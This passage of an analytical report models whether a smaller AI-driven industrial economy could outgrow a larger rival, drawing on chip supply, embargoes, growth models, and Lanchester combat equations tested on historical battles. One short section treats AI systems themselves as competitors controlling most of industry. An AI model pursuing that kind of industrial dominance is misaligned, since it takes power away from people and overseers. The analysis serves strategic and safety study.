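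Binder's figures support his view that chips would be a small share of the capital. With one server for every 130 workers, replacing the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States would take about $520 billion of servers and data centres, or 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. Only about half of that is chips. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher computing requirement could slow growth a great deal, but he expects falling computing costs to solve the problem before long.

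The reply about lead times also holds in a large economy. If a fab takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders must start eight times as much capacity each year as they finish. The economy can sustain this when chips are a small part of it. But because fabs take years to build, the supply of chips in the first years of a boom depends on decisions chipmakers made before it began.

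In *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 per cent a year to 17 or 18 per cent over the following two to three years. At that rate, an industrial base that needed chips in fixed proportion to its size would double only about every four years. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would hardly help because fabs are already highly automated.

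Most of the reasons given are delays. EUV machines have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembling and setting one up in a fab takes seven to nine months. A new leading-edge process usually needs another year or two before enough of its chips work, because engineers have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out what goes wrong. These delays keep output from jumping next year, but they don't prevent ASML's suppliers from building several factories at once. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 per cent improvement in growth rates a guess, and it is a poor guide to what a mature automated economy could do.

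Binder's argument about capital shares is much less reassuring for a small challenger. A base a thousandth the size of the United States would need perhaps $260 million of chips to replace its workers, but the cheapest advanced fab costs about 40 times that. The small capital share therefore helps only if the base can buy chips from outside.

A small base could avoid needing EUV lithography machines, which only one company knows how to make, by using older types of chips, though it would still need a fab of some kind. Another commenter pointed out that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of less advanced chips would be much easier. Many of the chips in motors, sensors and power supplies are already of older types. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, didn't require EUV machines and is about a third as fast as its successor at comparable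 work. Tripling the number of chips would still leave them at only a few per cent of a large economy's capital, though they would use more electricity.

### Knowledge as a missing part

A base can have every machine it needs and still lack the knowledge to run them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how serious this problem is. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone at which an AI population would have enough chips, power plants, mines and robots to keep multiplying if every human died. She thinks AIs could reach it within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

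Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by experiment.

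An embargoed challenger would be better off than the survivors in Lee's example, since it would keep its own engineers and whatever fabs it had. But it would lose foreign technicians and the experience of foreign suppliers. Cotra's first answer helps only if the training happens before the embargo or the challenger's own companies do it. Otherwise the challenger has to rely on experiments, each of which can take months in a fab.

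### How an embargo could stop a challenger

Forethought considers how much a country would lose if it stopped trading. No country can make every essential product. Without ASML, for example, America would have to rediscover what the company knows before it could make more advanced chips. As an illustration, Forethought supposes that suddenly ending trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the rest. It might also avoid most of the loss by separating gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

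Losing two-thirds of its output would set an economy back by less than two doublings, so one that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. If both sides suffered the same proportional loss, their size ratio wouldn't change, but the smaller side will usually depend more on imports. If only the smaller side lost two-thirds of its output, a ten-to-one disadvantage would become thirty to one. If it doubled every six months and the larger side doubled every year, overtaking would then take 4.9 years instead of 3.3.

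A pause in growth would do far more damage than a one-off loss. Suppose an embargo stopped the challenger's growth for four years, the time the United States took to build its wartime synthetic rubber industry, while the incumbent kept doubling every year. By the end, the incumbent would be 160 times larger than the challenger, which would need another 7.3 years to catch up. The pause would delay overtaking by eight years.

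For that to work, the incumbent must control every source of the missing part or persuade the countries that supply it to withhold it from the challenger. Export controls on AI chips, which Forethought describes as an early step towards such a policy, already depend on this kind of cooperation. A challenger with trading partners outside the incumbent's alliance would be much harder to stop. Chips are also small enough to smuggle.

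A challenger that expected an embargo could also stockpile imports, but the stockpile would last only a year or two, which is less time than a new fab needs. It would last longer if the challenger also needed fewer imports. If it could use older chips for most purposes and so cut imports from 2 per cent of inputs to 0.2 per cent, the stockpile would cost a tenth as much, and a four-year supply at yearly doublings would come to about 4 per cent of its annual purchases. Designing machines with fewer materials and simpler parts would reduce the need for imports further but make growth somewhat slower.

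The incumbent might depend on imports too. China makes many of the parts in American robot arms, and most of the world's dysprosium, which is used in heat-resistant magnets, comes from southern China and Myanmar. If the United States were the incumbent and China the challenger, each could withhold something the other needed. Missing parts would idle more factories on the incumbent's side, and the advantage would go to whichever side could replace its missing imports first.

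## Could the larger side match the faster growth?

The larger side could probably match the faster growth in most cases, because it can copy nearly everything that would make the smaller side faster. To overtake it, the smaller side would have to keep a shorter doubling time for years while the larger side tries to catch up. This is even harder if growth accelerates as industry expands, because the larger side would then grow faster when both have the same technology.

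### What could make a challenger faster

A challenger might double sooner because it reinvests more, has fewer rules to follow or uses better designs. Higher reinvestment is the easiest of these to match. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, two equal countries can each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if they save everything. After two years, a country that does so would be e^(0.4 × 2), or 2.2, times as large as one that saves half.

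An incumbent that began ten times larger than its rival and saved half its output would still be 4.5 times larger after two years. If it then saved everything, it would keep that lead. This would require a government willing to limit consumption, but no secret knowledge. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* predicts that a geopolitical race would drive saving very high. Saving more would help least during the start-up phase, when a shortage of machinery limits growth more than a shortage of savings.

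Rules could create a larger gap. Binder argues that if the United States renounced robots while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant. Their most likely advantages are quick permits and the power to hold down consumption. A democracy could adopt both in an emergency, but the power plants it then approved would still take time to build.

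Better technology would be the hardest advantage to match, because the incumbent has to learn the new designs and then rebuild its industry around them. Suppose the challenger's designs let it double every six months, while an incumbent ten times larger doubles every year. After two years the incumbent is only 2.5 times larger. If it learns the designs then, its old machines can start building the new kind, but only at their old pace. After t more years the incumbent's base has grown by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4^t, while the challenger's has grown by 4^t. The incumbent's lead therefore keeps shrinking until it levels off at 1.25 times the challenger's size.

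To avoid losing, the incumbent would have to learn the designs within about 2.3 years, a full year before the challenger would otherwise draw level. This estimate assumes that every old machine can switch to the new work immediately, so the real deadline would be earlier.

### Davidson's argument that the larger side pulls ahead

These calculations treat each side's doubling time as fixed until it changes its methods. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, Davidson argues that doubling times would keep shortening, and that this would favour the larger side.

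He assumes that AGI would let a country turn output into more labour by building more robots and chips. That labour produces more output, and this loop, together with the feedback loops economies already have, makes growth superexponential. He then supposes that countries neither trade nor copy one another, so each country's growth depends only on its own output. If they all follow the same growth curve, the largest is furthest along it and grows fastest. It would eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output.

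Davidson describes a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, that is a lead of 14 years. Both countries later accelerate along the same path, so the lead remains 14 years. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times larger.

To draw the curves, Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

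where Y0 is a country's starting size and k measures how much growth a given size produces. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

A challenger can still win if its k is high enough. Let the challenger start at 1 and the incumbent at R. Turning the equation upside down makes each curve a straight line:

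1 / challenger = 1 − k_S × t

1 / incumbent = 1/R − k_L × t

The lines cross when t = (1 − 1/R) / (k_S − k_L). The incumbent's own curve runs off to infinity when t = 1 / (R × k_L), so the crossing has to come before that. Putting the first expression below the second and simplifying gives the condition for overtaking:

**k_S / k_L > R**

A challenger facing an incumbent ten times its size needs a k more than ten times the incumbent's. In the table, the incumbent's first doubling takes one year.

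| Challenger's k, as a multiple of the incumbent's | Challenger's first doubling | Incumbent's lead after one year | Overtaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 19-fold | never |
| 5 | 2 years | 15-fold | never |
| 10 | 1 year | 10-fold | never |
| 12 | 10 months | 8-fold | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 6 months | none | 0.9 years |

A challenger whose k is five times as high still falls further behind, because the incumbent's size makes it double ten times as fast for the same k. As with steady growth, the challenger can win only if it starts out doubling faster than the incumbent. If it does, it wins sooner than it would under steady growth. When the challenger's first doubling takes six months and the incumbent's takes a year, the challenger overtakes in 0.9 years instead of 3.3.

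The equation probably exaggerates the incumbent's advantage, because it assumes that the growth rate doubles with every doubling in size. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes n doublings, the same derivation gives a threshold of R^(1/n) instead of R. A challenger facing an incumbent ten times its size then needs a k 2.2 times the incumbent's if n is 3, or 1.6 times if n is 5. A better design could plausibly provide an improvement of that size. Reinvestment alone might not, since a challenger that saves everything while the incumbent saves half has only twice the incumbent's k.

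The premise of accelerating growth is also open to question. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the economic models and find that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research as well would speed up the transformation, but automating research alone might not bring it about. However, a growth rate can jump to a higher level without continuing to rise. In Binder's calculations, where technology never changes, an incumbent's larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one. Davidson's argument needs technology to keep improving, and to improve faster in the larger country.

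### Trade and majorities

Davidson then raises objections to his own argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade extensively grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

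Forethought thinks AI could give one country that much. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from today's 1 to 3, America would produce about 73 per cent of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. This is weak evidence because it rests on one country's experience over four centuries.

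The United States and its allies already have a narrow majority. The shares Davidson lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, or 49 per cent without Australia.

Such a bloc would also set a precedent that endangers its own members. If 51 of 100 equal players outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. He also thinks a single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

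If growth depends on the size of the trading bloc, a small challenger that trades with most of the world could grow as fast as an incumbent ten times larger, at least until the incumbent persuades the challenger's partners to impose an embargo.

### How fast would designs spread?

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the countries that make them to others, the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States during the twentieth century. Chinese engineers built the AI model DeepSeek-R1 partly by copying American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Robots would be even harder to protect from copying, because a buyer can take one apart.

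The leading country's own companies would spread its technology too. AI that can design a factory is most valuable where there are workers, machines and materials to build it, and most of these are abroad. If several American firms had such AI, they would compete to sell its services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the United States richer.

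Forethought concludes that a leader with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Such an effort might come from an American-led bloc that extended its export controls on AI chips, or from a small group that seized power and used AI to control the economy. Davidson says the diffusion of technology is the part of the argument he is least certain about.

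In a doubling-time race, diffusion of technology would usually help the incumbent, since the challenger has the designs that replicate faster. A challenger that sold its robots abroad to pay for imports would give its larger rival samples to study.

Kokotajlo expects much less copying. He argues that secrets leak from human industries because thousands of people know them. If AI systems did the work, he says, almost no human would know anything worth stealing, and spies could not gain access by getting hired. He also thinks copying would be too slow. If one country's AI made progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers might still need months or years to understand a product, and by then it would be obsolete.

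Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too, and that people copying a product start with more clues than its inventors had. He also thinks rivals learn more from products and publications than from spies. Kokotajlo accepted that copying would speed up if both sides had similar AI, but they still disagree about whether the follower would have similar AI in time.

Kokotajlo concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. His example is Israel with a six-month lead in AI, though he concedes that a rival with more than ten times the computing power would probably catch up quickly.

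Six months is a very short time for a country with 2 per cent of the world's industry to match the rest. It would need 5.6 doublings, or about one a month, even if the rest did not grow. Davidson doubts anyone can know whether doubling times would fall below three months so soon. At one doubling every three months, the country would only grow fourfold in six months.

### When both sides reach the same limits

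Neither side can shorten its doubling time forever. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that even a very light solar power system could not double faster than about every ten days to a month. The same physical limit applies to both sides, so once both reach it, the ratio of their sizes stops changing.

This does not make the race a draw, because the side that gets there first grows much faster while the other is still catching up. Suppose the incumbent goes through the same sequence of doubling times as the challenger, but H years later. If doubling times fall from D_start to D_end, the challenger gains

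**doublings gained = H × (1/D_end − 1/D_start)**

A challenger that starts with a tenth of the incumbent's industrial base must gain 3.3 doublings to catch up. If doubling times fall from one year to four months, the challenger must stay 1.7 years ahead of the incumbent in technology. If they fall to one month, a lead of less than four months is enough. The shorter doubling times can become, the more it matters how quickly the incumbent can copy the challenger's technology. An incumbent that reached the shortest doubling time first would increase its lead in size.

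### Room on Earth and in space

Growth on Earth would stop before long, because all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 10 to 13 doublings. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's 18. Materials could run short earlier. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, panels on that scale would need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, several times the known resources.

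If one side grew only slightly faster than the other, the two together would fill the Earth before the challenger caught up with the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent starts with a quarter of the world's industry, ten times the challenger's share, and energy use grows in step with industry. If the world has room for 8 to 13 doublings, the steady-growth formula implies that the challenger's doubling time must be at least 19 to 26 per cent shorter than the incumbent's for it to catch up in time.

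A country's territory also limits how far it can grow. In a sunny place, Binder's panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre, so a country of 22,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Israel, would get 0.9 terawatts if it covered all its land with them, a twentieth of the world's current energy use. Nuclear or fusion power could raise this limit, but waste heat would remain a problem in such a small area. Kokotajlo accepts that a small leader would eventually have to take control of territory abroad or expand into space, or the rest of the world would catch up.

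Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so industry has far more room to grow in space. Forethought argues that claiming the energy available there could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output would normally lose its lead once it ran out of technologies to invent and others caught up. If it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, the others could not catch up.

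It is less clear whether a country could claim more than its share of output. *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* argues that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun, has a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage. One reader of the post questions whether settling the solar system adds any first-mover advantage beyond the ordinary effects of superexponential growth.

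There are some plausible reasons why the larger side might match the faster growth. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discusses scarce orbital slots, experience from repeated attempts, and the advantage of building with material that never has to leave Earth's gravity. It also suggests that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and asks whether this could offset China pulling ahead on Earth. A side losing the industrial race on Earth might therefore still win overall if it got enough self-replicating machinery into space before its rival.

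### A later AI against an entrenched one

The same arithmetic suggests that a new AI system would be in a weak position against an equally capable one that already ran most of industry. If both reinvested the same share of output, they would double at the same pace, and the newer system would never catch up. If growth accelerated with size, it would fall further behind. The newer system might find a design that grows faster, but the established one could find the same design, probably sooner, because it would have more factories to experiment in.

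The later system might still grow faster if the entrenched one had to spend much of its output on people. Suppose the entrenched system starts with a base as large as all present industry and reinvests half its output, growing at a rate of 0.40 a year. The later one starts a thousand times smaller, reinvests everything and grows at 0.80. It would take 17 years to catch up. By then the two together would be 2,000 times the size of present industry, which is close to the Earth's limit or past it. The entrenched system could also start reinvesting everything at any time before then. If it did so after ten years, it would still be 18 times larger than the later one.

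## What do Lanchester's equations predict when both sides are reinforced?

Lanchester's equations predict that a side with fewer weapons can still win a war if it makes enough new ones while it fights. The faster weapons destroy one another, the more production it needs, so a fast war favours whoever starts with the larger stock. In a doubling-time race, that would usually be the incumbent, perhaps even for a while after the challenger's industry had grown to the same size. Researchers have fitted the equations closely to the Pacific War and to Iwo Jima, but the equations fit daily records of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes poorly.

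### Aimed fire and the square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published his equations in 1916, and Mikhail Osipov developed similar ones independently in Russia. Let S be the number of weapons the challenger has and L the number the incumbent has. The attrition coefficient, a, is the number of enemy weapons that one weapon destroys per year. If every weapon can find a target and aim at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemy weapons are shooting:

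dS/dt = −a_L × L

dL/dt = −a_S × S

Multiplying the first equation by a_S × S and the second by a_L × L makes their right-hand sides identical. It follows that a_S × S² − a_L × L² stays constant throughout the war. If it is positive at the start, S can never reach zero while L still has weapons, so S wins. With S0 and L0 as the starting numbers, the condition is

**S wins if a_S × S0² > a_L × L0²**

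This is the square law. Doubling the number of weapons quadruples a side's strength, while doubling their effectiveness only doubles it.

*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* explains why by comparing 1,000 rifles with 200 machine guns, each with the firepower of 25 rifles. The two sides are equal. The machine guns have five times the total firepower, but five rifles can shoot at each machine gun, so it lasts only a fifth as long as it would against one rifle.

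Under the square law, the larger side also wins with few losses. If a side with 100 weapons fights a side with 50 of the same quality, it destroys all 50 and loses 13.

### Unaimed fire and the linear law

Artillery often fires into an area without seeing individual targets. The more targets the area contains, the more the shells hit, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

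dS/dt = −a_L × L × S

dL/dt = −a_S × S × L

The coefficients are now much smaller, because each equation multiplies them by both stocks. The quantity a_S × S − a_L × L stays constant, so S wins if a_S × S0 is greater than a_L × L0. This is the linear law, under which quantity and quality count equally. A series of one-to-one duels gives the same result, because the larger side's spare weapons are not used until an earlier duel ends.

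To beat an enemy with ten times as many weapons, a small challenger needs weapons 100 times as effective under the square law but only ten times as effective under the linear law. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a reason why the challenger might do better than the square law implies. Its few superior weapons can easily find targets among the enemy's many, while most of the enemy's weapons can't engage them, so at least the early part of the fighting may be closer to the linear law.

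### Adding constant production

Lanchester's original equations describe a battle between forces that receive no new weapons. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, uses the aimed-fire equations for entire wars and adds a constant reinforcement rate, P, the number of new weapons a side adds per year:

dS/dt = −a_L × L + P_S

dL/dt = −a_S × S + P_L

The war is in stalemate when each side destroys weapons exactly as fast as the other adds them, which happens when S equals P_L/a_S and L equals P_S/a_L. This balance is unstable. If S has slightly more weapons than P_L/a_S, it destroys L's weapons faster than L can replace them, so L's fire weakens and S's advantage grows.

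To find out which way the ball rolls, let s and l be the amounts by which the two stocks exceed their stalemate levels. The constant production terms cancel, leaving ds/dt = −a_L × l and dl/dt = −a_S × s. The combination √a_S × s − √a_L × l then grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts. S wins if it starts out positive, which gives

**√a_S × S0 + P_S/√a_L > √a_L × L0 + P_L/√a_S**

Suppose both coefficients are 1 a year. The challenger starts with 50 weapons and makes 60 a year, while the incumbent starts with 100 and makes none. The left side comes to 110 and the right side to 100, so the challenger should win.

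| Years | Challenger's weapons | Incumbent's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 79 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2.0 | 43 | 29 |
| 2.5 | 67 | 0 |

For more than a year the challenger loses weapons faster than it makes them. At its lowest point it has 30 weapons to its opponent's 60, the same two-to-one disadvantage it started with, and an observer could easily conclude that it was losing.

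The challenger does lose if both coefficients double to 2 and nothing else changes. Each side's weapons then destroy the other's twice as fast, and the challenger runs out of weapons after about five months, when the incumbent still has 79.

When the two sides' weapons are equally good, the side with the larger total of existing weapons plus 1/a years of production wins. If the coefficient a is 1, the challenger's 50 weapons and a full year's output of 60 give it 110. If a is 2, only six months' output counts, and 50 plus 30 is less than 100. If each weapon destroyed one enemy weapon a month, only one month's output would count, and the challenger would have to make more than 600 weapons a year to overcome a deficit of 50. Production therefore matters less when weapons are destroyed faster, because the war ends before new ones can accumulate.

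That lesson depends on aimed fire. If we add constant production to the linear-law equations, a_S × S − a_L × L changes at a steady rate of a_S × P_S − a_L × P_L. The side with the higher product of effectiveness and production eventually wins, however few weapons it starts with, because a shrinking stock gives the enemy fewer targets. In the example, the challenger would win at any coefficient, as long as the incumbent didn't overrun the challenger's factories while the challenger was weak.

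### What a challenger would need

Vandenbroucke also asks how much a country's economic size matters. He assumes that a country's initial stock is a fixed share of its GDP and that it devotes another fixed share to weapons during the war. If both sides choose the same shares, the victory condition reduces to

**a_S / a_L > R²**

where R is the size ratio. A country with half its enemy's economy needs weapons four times as effective, and one with a tenth needs weapons 100 times as effective. Vandenbroucke concludes that better technology makes up for a smaller economy less and less well as the gap widens.

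The table applies this to a race in which the incumbent starts ten times larger and doubles every year, while the challenger doubles every six months. It assumes that each side's stock and production are proportional to its size when war breaks out, and that production then stays constant.

| War begins after | Incumbent's size advantage | Effectiveness the challenger needs, square law | Effectiveness the challenger needs, linear law |
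|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 25 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |

Each year of delay cuts the required advantage under aimed fire by a factor of four, so an incumbent that trusted the square law would have a strong reason to attack early.

The assumption about stocks favors the challenger. A country builds up weapons over decades, so its stock reflects its past as well as its present size. A challenger that has just caught up in production could still have far fewer weapons. With equal production and equally good weapons, the side with the larger stock wins under aimed fire. The challenger could make up the difference by devoting more of its industry to weapons, but it would then grow more slowly.

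The Pacific War is one case in which the richer country began with the smaller force. In 1941 the American economy was five times the size of Japan's, but by Vandenbroucke's count the American Pacific fleet had only 0.89 million tons of warships, while Japan had 1.36 million.

### Bellany's ceiling

The political scientist Ian Bellany thought that long stalemates were the normal condition of modern war, which an unstable balance can't explain. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, assumes that each side's economy, population and allies set a ceiling on the forces it can support. Resupply slows as a side approaches its ceiling:

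dS/dt = ρ_S × (S_max − S) − a_L × L

dL/dt = ρ_L × (L_max − L) − a_S × S

S_max and L_max are the ceilings, and ρ is the rate at which a side fills the gap between its current force and its ceiling. Losses widen this gap and speed up resupply, which pushes both sides back towards the stalemate.

If the two sides have the same ρ and the same a, a stable stalemate requires ρ to be greater than a and the smaller ceiling to be more than a/ρ times the larger one. For example, if ρ is 2 and a is 1, a side with a ceiling of 60 can barely hold out against one with a ceiling of 100, and the forces settle at about 13 and 93. With a ceiling of 40, the weaker side would lose its entire force.

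Bellany estimates a/ρ at 0.71 for the Western Front in the First World War. He uses British and French losses of 1.6 million men in the first 16 months and a curve that John Voevodsky had fitted to the growth of armies in five American wars. The estimate assumes that both sides have the same coefficients. *War Duration* calls these assumptions "two big ifs" and notes that Voevodsky's curve described each side separately, while Bellany's derivation covers only their combined forces.

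Bellany's calculation is also inconsistent. He estimates the size of the armies after 16 months as if they had started from almost nothing, but elsewhere he puts the initial French force at 2 million. Using 2 million throughout raises a/ρ from 0.71 to about 1.06, and above 1 the model has no stable stalemate. His best numerical evidence therefore doesn't support his conclusion, although the long deadlock on the Western Front is some evidence for it.

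MacKay (2015) finds that stalemate is also the typical outcome when Lanchester's equations are combined with models of arms races and guerrilla war. But even a stable stalemate would do little to protect a challenger early in a race. At Bellany's ratio of 0.71, an incumbent would win if its ceiling were more than 1.4 times the challenger's.

### Tests with good fits

Vandenbroucke tested his model on the Pacific War, measuring weapons by ship tonnage. He collected monthly losses for both sides and counted new American ships in the month they entered service. He had no monthly figures for Japanese shipbuilding, so he assumed a constant rate that would make the Japanese fleet reach zero in the 45th and last month of the war.

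With five adjustable parameters, the model closely reproduces the cumulative losses of both navies. The estimated rate of Japanese reinforcement is 59,000 tons a month. Before the battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944, every 100 tons of Japanese ships sank an estimated 1.3 tons of American ships a month, and every 100 tons of American ships sank 4.1 tons of Japanese ships. At these rates, the victory condition adds about 3.6 years of production to each side's initial fleet, so production mattered far more than the size of the fleets in 1941.

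The fit is less impressive than it looks, because cumulative losses rise smoothly, which makes them easy to match, and Vandenbroucke chose when to change the coefficients after looking at the data. After Leyte Gulf, the Japanese coefficient rises from 1.3 to 29.3 per cent a month, while the American one falls from 4.1 to 0.9. He attributes the Japanese rise to kamikaze attacks and land-based aircraft, and the American fall to the arrival of many transport ships, which add tonnage but little firepower. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used the model in 1941 to predict a 20-fold change.

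He also calculates that building about 2.5 per cent more American ships each month would have shortened the war enough to reduce its total cost. This is because the model's Japanese fleet is so small in the last year that a slight increase in American strength would have destroyed it. He assumes that Japan would not have responded.

The square law's best-known success is its fit to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) used the aimed-fire equations with a term for reinforcements. The Americans landed 54,000 troops, then 6,000 more on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. The 21,500 Japanese defenders received no reinforcements. Engel estimated that each defender put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American 0.0106 defenders.

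Under the square law with these coefficients, the first 54,000 troops would still have won without the 19,000 reinforcements, but with about 31,000 casualties instead of 21,000. A larger force would have lost fewer troops because it would have destroyed the defending force sooner.

Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the test and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Engel's coefficients scored 0.994, but the linear law scored 0.903 and a wide range of other formulas scored above 0.99.

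Stymfal explains why so many models do well. Nobody recorded daily Japanese losses, so a model only has to match the size of the defending force at the beginning and the end. The battle was also an extremely rare kind of continuous fight to the death, in which neither side switched between attack and defence. All the models are given the dates and sizes of the two American reinforcements, which account for much of the variation in American numbers, so some of the high score is automatic.

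### Kursk and the Ardennes

Daily records for both sides exist for the German-Soviet battle of Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, used 15 days of the Kursk records and found that the equations fitted much better when he counted only units that were fighting, and that the linear law fitted best. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into a single measure of strength and found that no version with constant coefficients fitted either battle very well.

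*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) collects R² values from earlier studies, and the table compares them with those from Stymfal. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

| Battle and forces counted | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk, soldiers in units that were fighting | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
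| Kursk, combined strength | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Ardennes, combined strength | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Ardennes, soldiers only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Other tests had similar results. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the whole campaign. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that a square law with one constant coefficient per side didn't fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law often did worse than predicting the average in data from Kursk and Iwo Jima. The Iwo Jima finding is hard to reconcile with Stymfal's result. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests on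 the Ardennes and Kursk records that "they failed."

Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk, Soviet losses relative to German ones rose on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts that they would fall. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavier losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this alone could produce the pattern.

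They also found that the weight of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet troops had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, as the linear law would suggest. But for most of the battle, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present. If this is typical, counting weapons is a poor way to estimate firepower, and ammunition production could matter as much as the number of guns.

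Tactics mattered too. When Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases, such as German attacks on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. Using the average losses in each phase did equally well, so the improvement came from knowing who was attacking and how, rather than from the equations.

These failures make it unwise to rely on the square of the size ratio, or on any exact forecast of who would win. They don't refute the idea that production wins long wars, because the tests compare days within a single battle, when the ratio of forces changed far less than it might over a war between industrial powers. A challenger with more factories but fewer weapons could lose a fast war under the square law, but under the linear law it would win if it survived long enough. The historical evidence doesn't settle which law applies.

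### Assumptions that matter in an industrial war

Vandenbroucke's model has only one kind of weapon, which keeps destroying targets until the enemy destroys it. A cruise missile can be used only once, so a side can run out of missiles without the enemy destroying any. Interceptors can destroy missiles but can't attack the launchers. Counting all of these as one kind of weapon would hide the shortages most likely to decide a war.

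Fixed coefficients are a problem when both sides are improving their technology quickly. If the Japanese coefficient could change 20-fold in the Pacific War, a challenger with new designs might change its own at least as much within a few months. The incumbent could do the same by copying those designs or inventing countermeasures.

The equations also leave out geography. They assume that both sides can bring every weapon into the same fight at once, while a real incumbent may have to spread its forces over several continents. In an example from MacKay, one side has twice as many units, but the other's are three times as effective. The larger force wins if all the units meet at once, but if the smaller force can fight the two halves of the larger one in turn, it destroys both and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its units. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026)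 studies how an attacker should divide its force among several separate fights.

Distance could help the challenger if the incumbent can't transport enough of its weapons that far, or help the incumbent if it can cut the challenger off from its suppliers. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* summarises the political scientist Joshua Epstein's criticisms of the equations. He argues that crowding should limit how much a large force can concentrate its fire, and that armies in the equations never withdraw, so they can't give up territory to gain time. A challenger with rapidly growing factories would gain more from extra time than most armies would.

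The most important assumption in Vandenbroucke's model for an industrial race is that nobody attacks factories. Production is constant, so it neither grows during the war nor falls because of damage.

### When one side quits

Many wars end before either side runs out of weapons. Vandenbroucke therefore considers a "political" ending, in which a side sues for peace once its total losses reach a limit. His examples are the American withdrawal from Vietnam and the armistice of 1918, signed before Allied troops had entered Germany.

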